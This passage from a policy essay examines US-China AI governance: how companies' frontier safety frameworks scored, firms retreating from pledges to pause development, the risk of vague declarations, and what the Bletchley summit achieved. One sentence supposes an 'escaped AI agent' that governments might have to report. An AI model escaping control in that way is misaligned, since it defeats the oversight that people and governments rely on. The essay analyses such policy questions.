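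The promise companies made at the Seoul summit in 2024 was easier to check. They agreed to publish frameworks for managing severe risks before the Paris summit in February 2025, according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). Sixteen companies signed at first and four joined later. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) found that eight of the 20, including all three Chinese signatories (MiniMax, Zhipu and 01.AI), had still not published a framework by November 2025.

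The frameworks that did appear committed companies to fairly little. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 of them on 65 criteria, most adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%, so an impossible standard does not fully explain the low scores. Many companies wrote that they "may consider" important steps such as pausing development. Some measured their risks against those of competitors, which would allow all companies to lower their standards together if every company did it.

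The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 assessment, the newest large one, reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if their models came close to dangerous limits. Some now made a pause depend on what competitors did. Seven reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June, and Anthropic ranked first with a C+.

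Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) noted that the institute has long campaigned for strong action on AI risk and that several reviewers share its concerns. Mistral, which received the lowest score, told Axios that the method penalised companies whose models others can download and adapt. These objections concern the grades more than the retreat from pause pledges. Downs and colleagues would have predicted that retreat. A promise to stop at a distant limit is easy to make, but it becomes harder to keep as the limit approaches and competitors keep going.

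Companies' voluntary safety frameworks did give lawmakers something to build on. The EU's code of practice for AI developers and a California law now both refer to frameworks of this kind. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues say it is unclear what would count as a violation. But no legislature has authority over both the United States and China in the way that California has authority over companies that do business there.

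### Common words and a standard to cite

Supporters of declarations in both countries want a common vocabulary. The aisafetychina newsletter reported that Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University has called for talks on terminology and risk frameworks. Sam Bresnick has proposed a conversation about how each country sees the risks, which would also need shared terms. A declaration can help supply these terms because officials from both governments have to approve every word.

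Governments can approve the same words for different reasons. In 1972 Nixon and Brezhnev signed the Basic Principles Agreement, which was meant to set out how the superpowers would behave towards each other. It was so vague that it wrongly suggested the United States had accepted the Soviet view of how they could compete in other parts of the world. Lipson notes that the political scientist Alexander George used the term "pseudoagreement" for such vague passages.

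"Best practices", Bessent's phrase for the AI talks, could hide a similar disagreement. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), by Zhang Ao, Yu Yue and Li Ziyi, quotes Bessent as saying that the United States would put American best practices and values into AI models and spread them around the world. The researchers see this as an attempt to win a contest over global norms. A Chinese official who agreed to exchange best practices might expect a much more equal arrangement.

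Hidden disagreement about a declaration's terms does little harm while the text goes unused, but it becomes dangerous when one government relies on its own reading, for instance by assuming that the other will report an escaped AI agent. Experts can reduce this danger by defining the terms before anyone has to use them, and the American and Chinese glossaries are a start. A declaration is useful if it leads to such definitions, but harmful if officials treat it as a replacement for them.

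Vague wording is also hard to cite later. In 2018, Rosenstein could point to a specific promise. The Bletchley signatories accepted that safety testing mattered, but a government that ran no tests for years could still claim to be acting in the declaration's spirit.

Sun Chenghao, also of Tsinghua, proposes instead to extend the 2024 understanding on human control of nuclear weapons to Britain, France and Russia, and to add detailed ways to assess and control the risks. The chance to expand a short statement into a more detailed one is a better argument for a declaration than the hope of shaming a government that breaks it, but somebody has to do the follow-up work.

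### Permission to meet

A declaration may matter most to people who do not sign it, such as a scientist at a Chinese institute or a civil servant in Washington, because meeting the other side is less risky for them once both presidents have endorsed the subject. The researchers at Fudan University argue that communication has a "procedural value" of its own when conditions for broad cooperation are poor. They expected the Beijing summit of May 2026 to lead to meetings between officials before the next summit, and a first exchange took place that September.

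Some American experts agree. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution told VOA that even a modest agreement could be a foundation for later cooperation. Chris McGuire doubts that the relationship allows much more than the September results, but he still thinks dialogue can build confidence and help each government understand the risks.

The permission to meet that a declaration provides can expire. The official talks did not continue after Geneva, despite the Bletchley Declaration. Permission to meet is also much narrower than permission to hand over data, which Chinese scientists and American companies would have to get separately.

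Critics worry that governments will treat the meetings as an achievement in themselves. Kak called the New Delhi Declaration "another round of generic voluntary promises". Governments have used technical talks to delay harder decisions before, as critics of the 1988 nuclear experiment complained. The Fudan University researchers support dialogue but also want action, and they call access to advanced chips the most readily verifiable test of both sides' sincerity.

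Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, told AFP that the New Delhi commitments were "not completely inconsequential" and that the most important thing was to have any commitments at all. He wants governments to turn them into binding law. Whether Russell or Kak is right depends on what happens next, which is easier to judge when a declaration has a deadline and a named body. The September 2026 understanding at least included a date for the next exchange.

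Declarations may also make people feel safer than they are. Wang and colleagues warn that a company's public pledge can give the illusion of significant action, and the Future of Life Institute concluded that companies' stated commitments were an unreliable guide to their behaviour. Its reviewers included Russell and Yi Zeng, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing, so people in both countries contributed to this criticism. The Future of Life Institute keeps their individual grades confidential, however.

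Few experts seem to have taken false reassurance from the 2026 declarations. After the September summit, analysts told ABC News that substantial cooperation was unlikely anytime soon (*Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?*, 2026). The danger of false reassurance is greater when a promise concerns something outsiders can't see, such as whether a developer tested its strongest model.

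### The fear of one-sided restraint

Many American officials worry more about promises that only the United States would keep than about empty promises. *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says* (Seth, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Bessent ranked losing the lead to China above concerns about safety or jobs, and said China was willing to discuss AI only because the United States was ahead.

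Cai Cuihong of Fudan University has the opposite worry, writing in May that AI security should not become "an all-purpose justification" for restricting civilian AI, open-source models or scientific exchange. An American proposal to limit the release of open-weight models, for example, would mainly affect Chinese companies, even if both governments signed it.

Either complaint applies fairly weakly to a non-binding declaration, because a government that feels cheated can stop following it. Neither country has slowed its AI development because of the Bletchley or New Delhi declarations. ABC News reported that in September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei announced a precautionary slowdown and OpenAI's Sam Altman also scaled back development. American companies made those decisions, and Amodei warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead.

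The complaint is stronger when applied to what a declaration might lead to. If American regulators began to enforce a shared threshold and Chinese regulators did not, the restraint would be one-sided. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe, but that the value each places on AI in global competition makes it very difficult for them to act aggressively together. An agreement limited to measurement would avoid most of this problem.

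### What Bletchley changed

How useful Bletchley was as a first step depends on what would have happened without it, which differs for America's allies and for China.

The allies took several further steps after Bletchley, including the British and American tests, the Seoul texts and the International Network. Freshfields, an international law firm, says the Seoul summit was intended to build on Bletchley. Close allies would probably have cooperated on testing eventually, but the Bletchley summit gave them a deadline and a place to start.

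However, little of this work depended on the declaration that China endorsed. The plans for joint testing came from texts that China did not sign, and the allies could have written them even if China had not attended.

The companies' safety commitments also predate the Bletchley summit of November 2023. Companies made their first promises to the White House that July and began publishing frameworks for severe risks in September, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a review by METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models. The Seoul summit probably spread the practice to more companies, because it gave them a common promise and a deadline.

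It is hard to find a direct effect of the Bletchley Declaration on relations between the United States and China. The Geneva talks came out of Biden and Xi's meeting in California, two weeks after the Bletchley summit. The summit may have made AI risk easier to raise, but the two presidents could have started talks without it. The revival of the dialogue in 2026 owed more to Anthropic's Mythos model and to Trump's summits with Xi.

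The clearest shared product is a scientific report. Countries at Bletchley agreed to support a review of the evidence on frontier AI, led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who published an interim version in May 2024, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. It later became the International AI Safety Report. In May 2026 the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, one of Beijing's oldest foreign policy think tanks, cited that report to argue that AI abilities were advancing rapidly and that managing the risks had become a global issue. An American official could cite it to make the same argument. The report therefore provides useful common ground, but relying on the same summary of evidence is still far from producing evidence together.

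The allies' work may also have influenced China indirectly, as Chinese institutions seem to have copied some of the arrangements that developed after Bletchley. CnAISDA is a counterpart to the allies' safety institutes, and METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists a Carnegie article on how China's AI Safety Commitments for companies mirror the ones from Seoul. Chinese developers, however, have been slower to publish their own safety frameworks.
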